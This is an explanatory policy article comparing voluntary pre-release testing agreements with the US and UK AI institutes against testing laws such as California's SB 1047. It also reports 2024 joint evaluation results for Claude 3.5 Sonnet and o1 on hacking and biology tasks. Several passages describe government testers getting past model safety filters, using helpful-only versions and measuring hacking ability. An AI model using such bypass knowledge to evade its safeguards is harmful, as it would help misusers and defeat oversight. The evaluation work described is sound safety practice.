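# Voluntary AI testing agreements with the US and UK institutes as an alternative to testing laws

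## What a voluntary testing agreement is, and what a law would add

Under a voluntary testing agreement, a company that builds artificial intelligence lets a government body examine one of its models, usually before public release, although no law requires this. The agreements cover frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time. The US tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. The UK tester is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. Both institutes look for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at hacking or at guiding someone towards a biological weapon, and for weak safeguards, meaning flaws in the training, filters and monitoring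 that stop a model from helping with harmful requests.

A voluntary testing agreement is usually a memorandum of understanding, a written record of what two parties intend to do, which neither can normally enforce in court. The alternative is a statutory mandate, a legal duty to have models tested by someone outside the company. Developers, especially OpenAI, have pointed to their agreements when legislators proposed such mandates. Whether the agreements make a mandate unnecessary depends first on what testing requires and who can withhold it.

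### What a government tester needs

Before release, a frontier model exists only on computers that its developer controls. A laboratory can buy a car from a dealer to crash-test it, but nobody can buy an unreleased model, so testers cannot start until the developer opens an account for them.

The testers could wait for the release and sign up like any other customer, but *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes drawbacks to this. The filters around a public product can hide how capable the underlying model is. Limits on how often a customer may query the model can leave too few results for sound statistics. The public will also already have access to the model by the time the testers find any danger.

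Early access to the finished product would not be enough, because developers train it to refuse harmful requests. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in October 2024, lists the access its testers wanted. They wanted the public version and a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the training that makes a model refuse. They also wanted to switch the surrounding safeguards on and off, and to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a narrow task, as a determined misuser might. With both versions, a tester can measure separately how much the model could do for a criminal who got past the safeguards and how hard it is to get past them.

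UK AISI also asked for regular conversations with the engineers who knew the model best, and for the developer's own test results so that it could calibrate its own. Charnock and colleagues classify access to the model by depth. Black-box access lets a tester send questions and read answers. Grey-box access adds some of the internals, such as the probability the model assigns to each possible next word. White-box access opens everything and lets the tester retrain the model. Deeper access reduces false negatives, where testers miss a dangerous capability that exists. It can also reduce false alarms, which gives developers a reason to want it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that publishing more information would not replace this access, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret.

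Time is where practice has fallen furthest short. UK AISI described three tiers of testing:

| Tier | What it involves | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated tests across many areas | A few days to run; one to two weeks with checking and reporting |
| Standard | Manual work to draw out the model's full ability, new attacks on the safeguards, some expert probing | One to two weeks |
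| Elevated | Full expert probing, sometimes experiments with human subjects | Several weeks |

The institute had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues. That is less time than its lightest tier of testing takes from start to finish. The comparison is a little unfair, because the institute called its tiers an ideal and prepares its tests in advance so that it can run them immediately. But less than a week is too short for the slowest method, in which researchers compare how well people manage a task with the model and with ordinary tools such as an internet search. That method comes closest to measuring what a misuser would gain from the model.

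Testing of this kind burdens developers. A tester who has a helpful-only model and knows how the filters work could cause a serious leak, and a skilled outsider can sometimes use the word probabilities to work out a model's size and design. Engineers also have to spend time helping the testers. Charnock and colleagues think that precautions used in other industries, such as accounts that expire automatically, reading rooms on the company's premises and a single liaison officer, can probably deal with most of these problems. UK AISI gives each company and each testing exercise a code name and shares information with its own staff only when they need it. A developer bears these burdens whether or not it volunteered for testing.

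### Six questions to ask of any arrangement

Arrangements with similar names can differ a great deal in what they oblige anyone to do. Six questions bring the differences out.

1. Must the developer submit its model, or may it say no?
2. Which models are covered, and at what stage: during training, while staff use the model inside the company, or only at release?
3. How much time do the testers have, and how deep is their access?
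4. Who sees the results?
5. Can anyone delay the release?
6. Who can end the arrangement?

The timing of testing matters because a model can cause harm before release. It may be stolen, or the company's own staff may give it wide access to internal systems. It can also change after release. The AI Security Institute thought that a more sophisticated approach would test at intervals, when a model in training outperforms the previous best and again after release if the developer adds features such as web search or a longer memory for documents.

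Licensing differs from a testing duty in that it lets an authority delay a model's release, because the developer may not release the model until the authority approves it. A legislature can require testing and still leave the release decision to the company. Opponents of testing laws often have licensing in mind, so it helps to check which of the two a bill contains.

### An invented model under a memorandum

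Suppose a company, Larkfield, has a new model, Tern, and has signed a memorandum like those that OpenAI and Anthropic signed with the US institute in August 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* described those agreements as a framework for access to "major new models" before and after their release. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, pointed out that the agreements were not legally binding and carried no penalties.

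Tern finishes training in February, and Larkfield's engineers start using it to write code in March. The memorandum doesn't cover internal use, so nobody outside the company knows. Larkfield plans to release Tern on 20 May. Its managers decide that Tern is a major new model, and on 11 May they give the institute access to a helpful-only version, without fine-tuning. Within the week, the testers find a phrasing that gets past the filter on biological questions and tell Larkfield. Its engineers fix the filter, and Tern goes on sale on 20 May as planned. The public learns of this from one paragraph in Larkfield's own report.

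This is a good outcome, because the testers found a weakness and the company fixed it without needing lawyers. But Larkfield decided the answers to nearly all of the six questions. It chose the version and the nine days, and it could have declined testing altogether. It could also have disagreed with the finding and released Tern unrepaired, because the testers had no power to delay anything. In the autumn it builds a successor, describes it as an update and sends it to nobody for testing. The following year a new chief executive ends the arrangement by letter. None of this breaks the law. The government can end the arrangement just as easily, or assign its institute other work.

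The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about the testing and did not cover every frontier developer.

### The same model under a testing statute

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a US bill, can serve as an example of a testing law. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it in September 2025, and the Senate referred it to a committee. It would set up a testing programme at the Department of Energy. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reported that developers whose systems crossed a set threshold of computing power would have to take part before putting them on the market. PolicySoup's *S. 2938 (119th) Bill Overview* adds that officials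 could request code, training data and model weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). LegisLetter's *S. 2938* puts the fine for non-compliance at $1,000,000 a day or more.

Suppose Congress has passed something similar, with a few invented details. Larkfield's use of computing power on Tern was above the threshold, so it must submit the model whether or not its managers consider it "major". The testers can demand fine-tuning and have thirty working days, which pushes the release from May into late June unless Larkfield starts earlier. Their findings go to the department, with a summary for Congress. If Larkfield sells Tern without going through the programme, it faces a daily fine. A new chief executive cannot end these obligations by letter, because only Congress can repeal the law.

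The law would still not cover internal use, because the duty begins only when a model goes on the market. Larkfield's engineers have been using Tern since March as freely as they could under the memorandum, and a legislature that wants to cover such use has to write that into the law. A threshold also gives developers a reason to build models that stay just below it. Larkfield could train a smaller model to imitate Tern's answers, which would have much of Tern's ability and use a fraction of the computing.

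The invented statute also does not say whether Larkfield may release Tern after the thirty days regardless of what the testers found. If it may, the law adds certainty, time and a record held by officials, but Larkfield still makes the final decision. If the department has to approve the release, the law becomes a licensing regime, and officials need a standard for passing. In 2024, UK AISI thought the science was too young for its tests to certify a system as safe. That is a sound objection to requiring a pass, but a much weaker objection to requiring access, because access helps testers improve weak tests. Congress would also have to fund skilled testers, and a department without them could learn very little in thirty days.

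### The case for agreements, and the objection

People who think the agreements suffice make three claims. One is that governments hold knowledge that testing requires. To judge whether an answer about chemistry would help somebody build a weapon, a tester has to know which steps defeat most would-be builders, and governments keep that secret. The AI Security Institute has said of its own work that tracing the path from a capability to a real harm often takes highly sensitive information, which government testers can use. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement of May 2026, describes agreements that support testing in classified settings and a task force of specialists from across the government. This is a strong argument against leaving testing to a state such as California, which has no such secrets to draw on, but it does little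 to count against a federal law, because Congress could send developers to the same agencies. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would send them to the Department of Energy, which runs the country's nuclear weapons laboratories.

Defenders also say that developers already give access, so a legal duty would mainly add cost. NIST's announcement supports the claim about access. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models, and developers frequently supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed. But the announcement doesn't show how complete the access is, because NIST didn't report how many frontier models reached the public untested or how many days testers had for each model.

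A testing law should add little expense for a company that already hands over whatever the law would require. The expense would fall mostly on companies that hold back, which are the ones legislators worry about. A defender of voluntary agreements can answer that a legal duty brings lawyers, paperwork and fixed waiting periods even for willing companies, and that engineers speak less freely to a visitor who can have their employer fined. The point about engineers seems the strongest part of the defender's case, because so much of the testers' list consists of candid technical conversation, which a law is poorly suited to produce.

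The remaining claim for voluntary agreements is that they can adapt faster than a law. NIST said its agreements were drafted with the flexibility to respond rapidly as AI advances, and testers do need to change course often. UK AISI, for example, widened its range of tests within its first year. A number in a statute, such as a threshold of computing power, can be out of date before the next election. The usual remedy is to put the testing duty in the statute and leave thresholds and methods to an agency that can revise them. This works, but it is slower than changing an agreement when both parties want the change.

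The objection to voluntary agreements is that the same flexibility lets a company do less, because it can decline an agreement, narrow it or drop it. The Congressional Research Service said that a voluntary review scheme President Trump created in June 2026 could leave gaps if major developers stayed out, if the criteria covered too few models, or if the review was too short to find the risks. *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, published by the developers' own industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, describes outside assessment as something member firms carry out "where appropriate", and the firms decide when it is appropriate.

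The objection so far is about what a developer could do. A defender of voluntary agreements may fairly ask whether any developer has done it, and whether a law would have changed the result. Answering that requires looking at the record of the agreements, which starts with a set of promises made to the White House.

### The promises and the order of 2023

On 21 July 2023, the Biden administration announced that seven companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, had accepted voluntary commitments on AI. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine counted eight commitments in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023). The most relevant here was a commitment to internal and external red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. The tests were to cover biological, chemical and radiological risks, hacking, and whether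 a model could copy itself.

The White House's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies* (2023) addresses the six questions in little detail. The outside testers were to include independent experts, but the text does not mention a government institute. Commitments about particular models applied only to those more powerful than the industry's best released models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. The companies promised to publish reports on their safety evaluations, but could leave out dangerous capabilities where disclosing them would be irresponsible. The commitments gave nobody the power to delay a release. An Associated Press report carried by PBS on the day of the announcement, *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* (2023), noted that they did not settle who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices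 deceptive business practices, might still have acted against a company that broke such a public promise, but only for misleading the public, and this would not have got a model tested.

Neither side presented the list as a permanent substitute for law, and the idea that voluntary testing might replace a law came later. The companies said they intended the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, and the administration called them "only a first step" towards binding obligations. When eight more companies joined in September, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described the commitments as a bridge to government action.

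On 30 October 2023, Biden signed Executive Order 14110. For its firmest provision he used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets a president direct private industry for national defence. Section 4.2 of the order told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, the most powerful models. Until the department set its own criteria, the threshold was 10^26 computing operations used in training, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Companies had to report their training plans, how they protected the model weights and who held them, and the results of their safety tests.

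This was compulsory and, unlike the commitments, it reached back to the training stage. It required disclosure but did not oblige a company to let an outsider run a test. Until federal guidance on testing was in place, a company had to hand over the results of any red-teaming it had done on the listed dangers, so one that had tested little had little to report. *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024) reported that the tests still had no common standard when the administration began to put the duty into effect in January 2024, so officials would be reading results that each company had produced in its own way.

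The reporting duty was also easier to remove than a statute would have been. President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025, with one line of the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025), which also revoked dozens of other orders. It did not list the memoranda that OpenAI and Anthropic had signed with the US institute five months earlier.

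## August and September 2024: the US memoranda and California's SB 1047

Those memoranda became public on 29 August 2024, when NIST announced that OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to let its AI Safety Institute test their models. On the same day, California's Senate gave final approval to Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), which would have placed legal duties on both companies. Eight days earlier, OpenAI had written to the bill's author that frontier AI was a matter for the federal government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar point when he welcomed the new agreement.

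### What NIST announced and what it withheld

OpenAI and the institute had been preparing their agreement for at least a month. On 31 July Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, said at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, that every leading frontier developer had committed to work with her staff on tests before deployment, according to CSIS's transcript, *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024). The next day Altman wrote on X that OpenAI was working with the institute on an agreement to give it early access to the company's next model, as PetaPixel's *OpenAI Promises to Provide US Government Early Access* (2024) reported. The announcement's timing, on the day of the Senate vote, is therefore weak evidence of a connection between the two.

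NIST said the institute would get access to major new models before and after release, and would work with the companies to research how to measure a model's capabilities and risks and how to reduce those risks. The institute also planned to suggest safety improvements to each company, in close collaboration with UK AISI. Anthropic already shared some of its models with UK AISI, according to Axios' *AI giants pledge to share new models with feds* (2024).

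By then, sixteen companies had accepted the White House's general commitments on AI. FedScoop judged that the new agreements went deeper because they allowed for the review of actual models, but only two of the sixteen had signed one. Some of the others, such as Adobe, did not build frontier models, but NIST also announced no agreement with Google or Meta, which did.

NIST did not release the memoranda, so outsiders can't say exactly what the two companies agreed to. A spokesperson cited "commercial sensitivities", according to Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing*. The reason is believable, since a testing schedule would reveal a release schedule. But without the text, most of the six questions remain open. NIST did not disclose what makes a new model "major" or who decides, how many days the testers get, whether they receive a helpful-only version, or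 how a party can leave. A legislator who wanted to rely on the memoranda instead of passing a law would have had to take their terms on trust.

In *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit*, Haven (2024) considered the agreements a significant step but wrote that it was not yet clear how effective they would be. Haven pointed to a similar arrangement that companies had made with the British institute in 2023.

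### What SB 1047 would have required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote SB 1047. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million. The computing threshold matches the one in Biden's executive order. The bill also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model, if the fine-tuning itself used enough computing and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency would have reset the computing thresholds every year.

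The bill aimed to prevent what it called critical harms. These included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage. They also included harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human supervision and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

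Before training a model, a developer had to protect it against theft and misuse and build in the ability to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training and every copy of the model the developer controlled. It also had to write a safety and security protocol explaining how it would test the model, how the tests dealt with possible later changes to the model, and what would lead it to shut the model down. The developer had to publish a redacted copy of the protocol and show the full one to California's Attorney General on request.

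Before releasing a model, the developer also had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm, keep records detailed enough for an outsider to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care in implementing safeguards. It could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

The same requirements applied before the company could use the model internally, unless the use was for training, evaluation or compliance with the law. Larkfield, the invented company in the earlier example, would have had to finish its assessment by March, when its engineers began using Tern, rather than by the release in May.

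After a model's release, the bill would have given the developer 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as the theft of the model's weights, to the Attorney General. A senior officer would have had to sign a yearly statement of compliance. From 2026, the developer would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the audit report. The bill would have protected employees from retaliation if they told the state about dangers.

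None of these provisions required outside testing of an unreleased model. The developer ran the tests, and the auditor checked whether the developer had complied with the law. SB 1047 therefore imposed a duty of care, with paperwork and inspections to show whether the company had met it, rather than a statutory testing mandate of the kind in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. It was not a licensing scheme either, because no official had to approve a release.

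| Question | The August 2024 memoranda | SB 1047 as passed |
|---|---|---|
| Must the developer submit its model? | No law required it; two companies agreed to give access | No, but the developer had to test the model itself |
| Which models, and at what stage? | "Major new models", before and after release | Models above the thresholds, from before training, including internal use |
| How much time and access? | NIST withheld the terms | Outside auditors could see unredacted documents; no outsider had a right to test the model |
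| Who sees the results? | The institute and the company, with UK AISI helping on feedback | The Attorney General, with redacted documents for the public |
| Can anyone delay the release? | NIST mentioned no such power | The developer had to hold back a model that posed an unreasonable risk; the Attorney General could ask a court for an order |
| Who can end the arrangement? | NIST withheld the terms | The legislature by repeal, or Congress by overriding state law |

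SB 1047 capped the fine for a developer's first violation at 10 percent of the market price of the computing used to train the model, and at 30 percent for later violations. For a model at the bill's minimum cost of $100 million, the caps come to $10 million and $30 million. The fines applied only if the violation had caused injury, damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The Attorney General could also seek damages and court orders.

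### OpenAI's letter of 21 August

OpenAI (2024) explained its opposition in a letter to Wiener, signed by its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon. Kwon said that OpenAI supported federal regulation and that rules for frontier models should be "shaped and implemented at the federal level". He left the states a narrower role, on issues such as biased hiring software, deepfakes and the building of data centres.

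Kwon's main argument was about national security. SB 1047 dealt with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, and gave enforcement to the state's Attorney General and oversight to a new Board of Frontier Models. Kwon thought such dangers should be left to federal bodies that had the technical knowledge and could handle the international consequences, such as the National Security Council, the intelligence agencies, NIST and the US AI Safety Institute. He added that experts were scarce, so states that tried to hire their own would weaken the federal effort.

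He also argued that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and help China, and that companies might leave California. He quoted Zoe Lofgren, a California congresswoman and the senior Democrat on the House science committee, on the risk of companies leaving. Her own letter had reached Wiener two weeks earlier (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024).

The letter does not mention the memoranda, which NIST had not yet announced, or the negotiations that Altman had already made public. It describes the institute as a home for expertise and as the beneficiary of a bill in Congress. To show that the federal government was already acting, Kwon cited the 2023 White House commitments, Biden's executive order, several international declarations and a few bills that Congress had not passed.

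Kwon mistakenly wrote that OpenAI had "signed on to" the executive order, which he described as including a series of voluntary commitments. The commitments were a separate, earlier document, and the order's reporting duty was compulsory, so it applied without any company's agreement. Kwon thereby obscured some of the best evidence for his own case, since the reporting duty showed that the federal government could bind frontier developers when it chose to.

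The bill he singled out for support was S. 4178, the U.S. Congress' *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024). It would have given the institute a basis in statute but would not have bound anyone. In the version introduced in April 2024, the institute's mission was to help companies and agencies develop voluntary best practices. It could evaluate AI systems using information that was public or that companies had volunteered, but that version gave it no power to demand more. A Senate committee approved an amended version on 31 July, according to LegiScan's *US SB4178* (2024), but the bill did not become law. Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026) reported that the standards were still voluntary when senators reintroduced the bill in February 2026.

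OpenAI opposed state regulation of frontier models and said it favoured federal regulation, but the federal bill it offered as an example, S. 4178, was a plan for voluntary standards. OpenAI's letter did not ask for any step beyond that. On a charitable reading, the bill could still have been a first step towards giving a new institute powers, since the institute would first need staff, money and a legal footing.

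Altman came closer to connecting the memoranda with the California dispute, though he did not name SB 1047. After NIST's announcement, he wrote on X that OpenAI was happy to have agreed to pre-release testing of its future models and that "it's important that this happens at a national level", a line Nextgov/FCW quoted. The bill was then on its way to the governor, and anyone following the subject would have had it in mind. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety* (2024) mentioned the bill that same morning.

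Altman's remark does not work as an argument against SB 1047. "This" refers to pre-release testing by a government institute, and the bill did not propose any such testing at state level.

### The replies from Wiener and two former employees

Wiener replied that OpenAI's letter did not criticise a single provision of the bill, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He was nearly right, because although Kwon objected to the state having the power to enforce safety protocols on weapons risks, he didn't identify any duty that OpenAI would find unreasonable or impossible to carry out.

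Wiener also replied that the bill asked the large laboratories to do what they had already promised. Two former OpenAI employees, William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, made the same point in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (2024), addressed to Governor Gavin Newsom and the leaders of the legislature. They wrote that developers had already largely agreed to the bill's requirements, first at the White House and then at a 2024 summit in Seoul. They thought the main difference was that the bill would make companies show the public that they were keeping their word, and would impose consequences if they weren't.

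SB 1047's requirements largely overlapped with the 2023 commitments, but the commitments included no yearly outside audit and no fines. A company could sincerely promise to test its models and still object to a prosecutor second-guessing the tests. Still, the overlap puts OpenAI in an awkward position. If a company already does most of what a bill requires, it can't also claim that the requirements themselves would drive it out of the state, so it has to base its objection on the enforcement.

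The value of that enforcement depends on whether companies keep such promises without it. Saunders and Kokotajlo said they had resigned because they no longer trusted OpenAI to develop its systems safely. They alleged that the company had deployed GPT-4 in India in breach of its own safety procedures, and that it had made departing staff give up the right to criticise it or risk losing shares worth millions of dollars. Both accusations come from people who had fallen out with their employer. The allegation about India is still the more relevant one, because an outside auditor would look for breaches of a company's own safety procedures.

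They also called the federal efforts that Kwon had cited "woefully inadequate", saying these did nothing to protect whistleblowers or to stop a company from releasing a product that would foreseeably cause a catastrophe. They didn't expect Congress to act in time, and noted that if it ever did, it could override California's law. OpenAI responded that it strongly disagreed with the pair's "mischaracterization of our position on SB 1047", Digital Trends reported.

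Fortune (2024) reported that Anthropic, the other company with a memorandum, told Newsom the amended bill's benefits likely outweighed its harms. Anthropic still worried about overly broad enforcement and reporting requirements.

### Newsom's veto

The bill passed the Assembly on 28 August and the Senate the next day. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, gives the Senate vote as 29 to 9. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September.

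In his veto message, Newsom (2024) gave a different reason from OpenAI's, objecting that the bill selected models by their cost and size. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous, so the law could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that a large model would face strict standards even when people used it for trivial tasks. He wanted rules that took account of where people used a system and were based on evidence about what systems could do.

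Newsom wrote in his veto message that the US AI Safety Institute was developing guidance on national security risks. He listed this with the risk analyses of California's own agencies as examples of expert work in progress. He did not mention the memoranda, OpenAI or Anthropic, so the message provides no evidence that the testing agreements led him to veto the bill, though they may have made the veto easier to defend.

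Newsom contradicted OpenAI on who should regulate AI. He disagreed with "those who say" that California had no role in regulating the technology's national security implications, and thought a California-only approach might well be warranted, especially if Congress did nothing. He also wanted clear and enforceable consequences for bad actors, which an unenforceable memorandum could not provide.

His complaint about size has some merit, since a threshold set for the largest models would miss a small one trained for biology. But it applies equally to the memoranda, which covered "major new models" from two companies. SB 1047 would also have required a state agency to update the bill's computing thresholds every year, although the $100 million minimum would have stayed in the law, adjusted only for inflation.

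The institute's guidance was an odd argument against the bill, because the bill relied on it. The bill required developers to consider the guidance when carrying out their duties, and it required California's own audit rules to be consistent with it. In late July the institute had published a draft on preventing the misuse of advanced models, with seven objectives and, by Kelly's count, 21 best practices. Her interviewer at CSIS, Gregory Allen, stressed that the draft encouraged these practices and did not require them. SB 1047 would not have required developers to follow such guidance, but it would have required them to consider it, which federal law did not.

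In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener called the laboratories' commitments admirable, but said that voluntary commitments "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public". He also said that the veto left the companies without binding restrictions from US policymakers. He was slightly overstating this, since Biden's reporting duty was still in force, though it did not block any releases.

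### Does federal expertise count against a state duty?

The argument from expertise has held up better than anything else in OpenAI's letter. Kelly made the positive case for it at CSIS, saying her institute could call on the defence and intelligence agencies for hacking, and on the departments of Homeland Security, Energy, and Health and Human Services for biological risks. California's nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have had one expert on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and one on the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, who could not have replaced the national laboratories.

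Under SB 1047, that board would have approved regulations and guidance, not examined models. OpenAI's argument would have been very hard to answer if the bill had required the board to test models for their usefulness in building weapons. Most of what the bill required of companies could also be done without classified knowledge. A company can write a protocol, keep records, build a shutdown procedure and report a theft without it, and an auditor can check that the company has done so.

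Kwon's point about scarce staff is weaker for the same reason, but it still partly holds. The bill would have created work for private auditors who understood frontier models. Few people had that expertise in 2024, and some of them might otherwise have gone to work for Kelly.

Secret knowledge would have mattered most in judging whether a model posed an "unreasonable risk". The developer would have made that judgement first, perhaps without it. If the Attorney General disagreed, the state would have had to prove its case in court, possibly with evidence that only federal agencies held and might refuse to release. This is a serious weakness in the bill, and OpenAI could have argued this point more forcefully than it did.

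The memoranda would have complemented SB 1047 by helping developers with this problem. OpenAI could have given a model to the institute, learned what federal experts thought of it, and used the findings in the assessment that California would have required. SB 1047 also gave developers a reason to do this, because a court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care could consider how rigorously it had investigated the risks.

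Federal findings would also have created evidence that could be used against a developer in court. A company that feared a lawsuit might not have wanted a government tester to record that its model could help someone make a nerve agent. Liability could therefore have led companies to cooperate less with the institute, which they were free to do because cooperation was voluntary. It is hard to know how strong this effect would have been. But refusing the tests would have been risky too, because the bill would have required developers to assess their models anyway, and a company that had turned down the best available testers would have looked bad in front of a judge.

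These points concern federal officials' expertise, but OpenAI's argument doesn't address what those officials may demand of companies. Kelly told her audience at CSIS that the institute was "not a regulatory organization". Communications Daily's *AI Safety Institute 'Cultivating Environment of Safety'* (2024) explained that the institute could therefore only encourage companies to show it their models. Federal expertise is a good reason to have federal testers, but it doesn't follow that companies should be free to turn them away or that states should impose no duties of their own in the meantime.

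Kelly answered the worry about compulsion by saying that industry has "a real incentive to get this right", because an accident could be one of the biggest obstacles to innovation. That incentive is real, but it works best when the harm falls on a company's own customers and people can trace it back to the company, and less well when the victims are strangers or a rival is about to release first. Allen then asked her why the government needed its own testers if companies already had good reason to be safe. She replied that the stakes were very high and that protecting national security and public safety was a core function of government. Her reply was good, and it is also a reason not to let each company decide whether the government may test its models, though Kelly did not draw that conclusion.

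Kwon closed his letter by comparing AI with the telephone and the internet, which he said the federal government primarily regulates. The telephone is an unhelpful example for him because telephone companies answer to the Federal Communications Commission, which makes binding rules and can fine them for violations. The AI Safety Institute could do neither. A federal regime like the one for telephones would have been a much stronger reason to keep California from regulating AI.

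SB 1047 also left room for such a regime, because its text yielded to federal law wherever the two conflicted and federal law preempted it. The bill would therefore have filled a gap until Congress passed a law overriding it. OpenAI had reason to fear a patchwork of state laws, since other states could have copied the bill with variations, and a company might then have faced several sets of auditors. But that risk is a reason for Congress to pass one national law, and a poor reason to go without any law until it does.

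The argument from federal expertise implies a federal duty to submit models for testing, which OpenAI did not ask for in 2024. In August 2025, it asked California in a public letter to align its rules with national standards (OpenAI, 2025). In September 2026, Lehane (2026) called for mandatory national safety requirements on the company's behalf in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*.

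Even if Newsom had signed SB 1047, federal testers would still have needed a company's permission to examine an unreleased model. The memoranda would still have been the only announced US agreements that gave this permission.

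## November 2024 to September 2025: what the tests produced

On 19 November 2024, less than three months after NIST announced the memoranda, the US and UK AI safety institutes published a joint technical report on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). They published a second joint report, on OpenAI's o1, on 18 December. In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each described weaknesses that the institutes had since found in their products and safeguards. The institutes wrote the joint reports themselves, but most of the detail about 2025 comes from the companies.

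### How the institutes tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

Each institute ran its own tests, and both gave each developer their initial findings before release. They described the length of their access only as "a limited period". The public saw the results four weeks after Anthropic released its Claude model on 22 October and 13 days after OpenAI released o1 on 5 December.

In many of the tests, the model worked as an agent, meaning it took a series of actions to reach a goal. The testers' software sent it a task and a list of tools. The model proposed an action, and the software carried it out on an isolated virtual computer and sent back the result. This continued until the model succeeded or ran out of steps.

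To test hacking, both institutes used "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model has to break into a system and find a hidden piece of text. The US institute took 40 public challenges from professional-level competitions. UK AISI used 47, including 32 private ones written by its own staff and outside experts. Private challenges are useful because the public ones and their solutions may be in a model's training data. The model had ten attempts at each challenge, and the testers counted it as solved if any attempt worked. This rule is sensible for hacking because an attacker can usually tell whether an attack has worked and try again if it hasn't.

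UK AISI also graded its challenges by the skill they required. A "technical non-expert" might be a software engineer who knows little about security, and an "apprentice" has one to three years of professional security experience.

The US institute used nine tasks to test each model's ability to develop AI. In each task, the model had to make another machine-learning model more accurate or faster. A score of 0 percent meant no improvement and 100 percent meant matching the best human result. UK AISI set software and reasoning tasks, most of which would take an expert less than an hour.

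The testers compared the upgraded Claude with its predecessor and with two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-preview. They compared o1 with all four of these models. The scores below are for models from late 2024 and do not indicate what current models can do.

| Test | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US hacking challenges | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
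| UK hacking challenges, non-expert level | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| UK hacking challenges, apprentice level | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| US AI development tasks | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK software engineering tasks | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK general reasoning tasks | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

### How much the scores could show

Most of these differences are small. The Claude test had only 14 apprentice-level challenges, so 36 percent against 29 percent means the new model solved five and the old one four. On the American challenges, the upgraded Claude solved 13 of 40 and the best comparison model solved 14. The clearest result was that o1 solved 18 of 40, including three cryptography challenges that no other model had solved.

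The scores also changed between reports. UK AISI scored the upgraded Claude at 36 percent on apprentice-level challenges in November and 46 percent in December. On the American AI development tasks, the older Claude's score fell from 46 percent to 30 percent after the US institute changed the limits on steps and time. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) gave two figures for o1 at the apprentice level, 46 percent in the summary and 36 percent in the detailed results. NIST used 36 percent in its own summary.

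Swings of this size would have complicated a law that barred the release of any model above a certain score. The institutes did not claim their tests could support such a rule. In both reports, they called the findings preliminary and warned readers not to treat them as a sign that a model was safe or appropriate to release.

The testers had several reasons to be cautious. They had spent far less on running the models than it would have cost to pay people to do the same tasks, so a determined user might get more out of a model than they had. The version of o1 they received also had faults in using tools and formatting answers. The testers adapted their software to help the model recover from errors, but a version without the faults might have scored higher. UK AISI wrote that it could not assess the upper limit of o1's hacking ability in the time available.

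In biology, the US institute gave the models multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory work, such as reading data from a paper or working with DNA sequences, and compared their results with those of PhD-level experts. The upgraded Claude did worse than the experts on three of the five question sets, about as well on one, and slightly better on the sequence questions when it had suitable software. In the main tests, o1 matched the experts on only one set.

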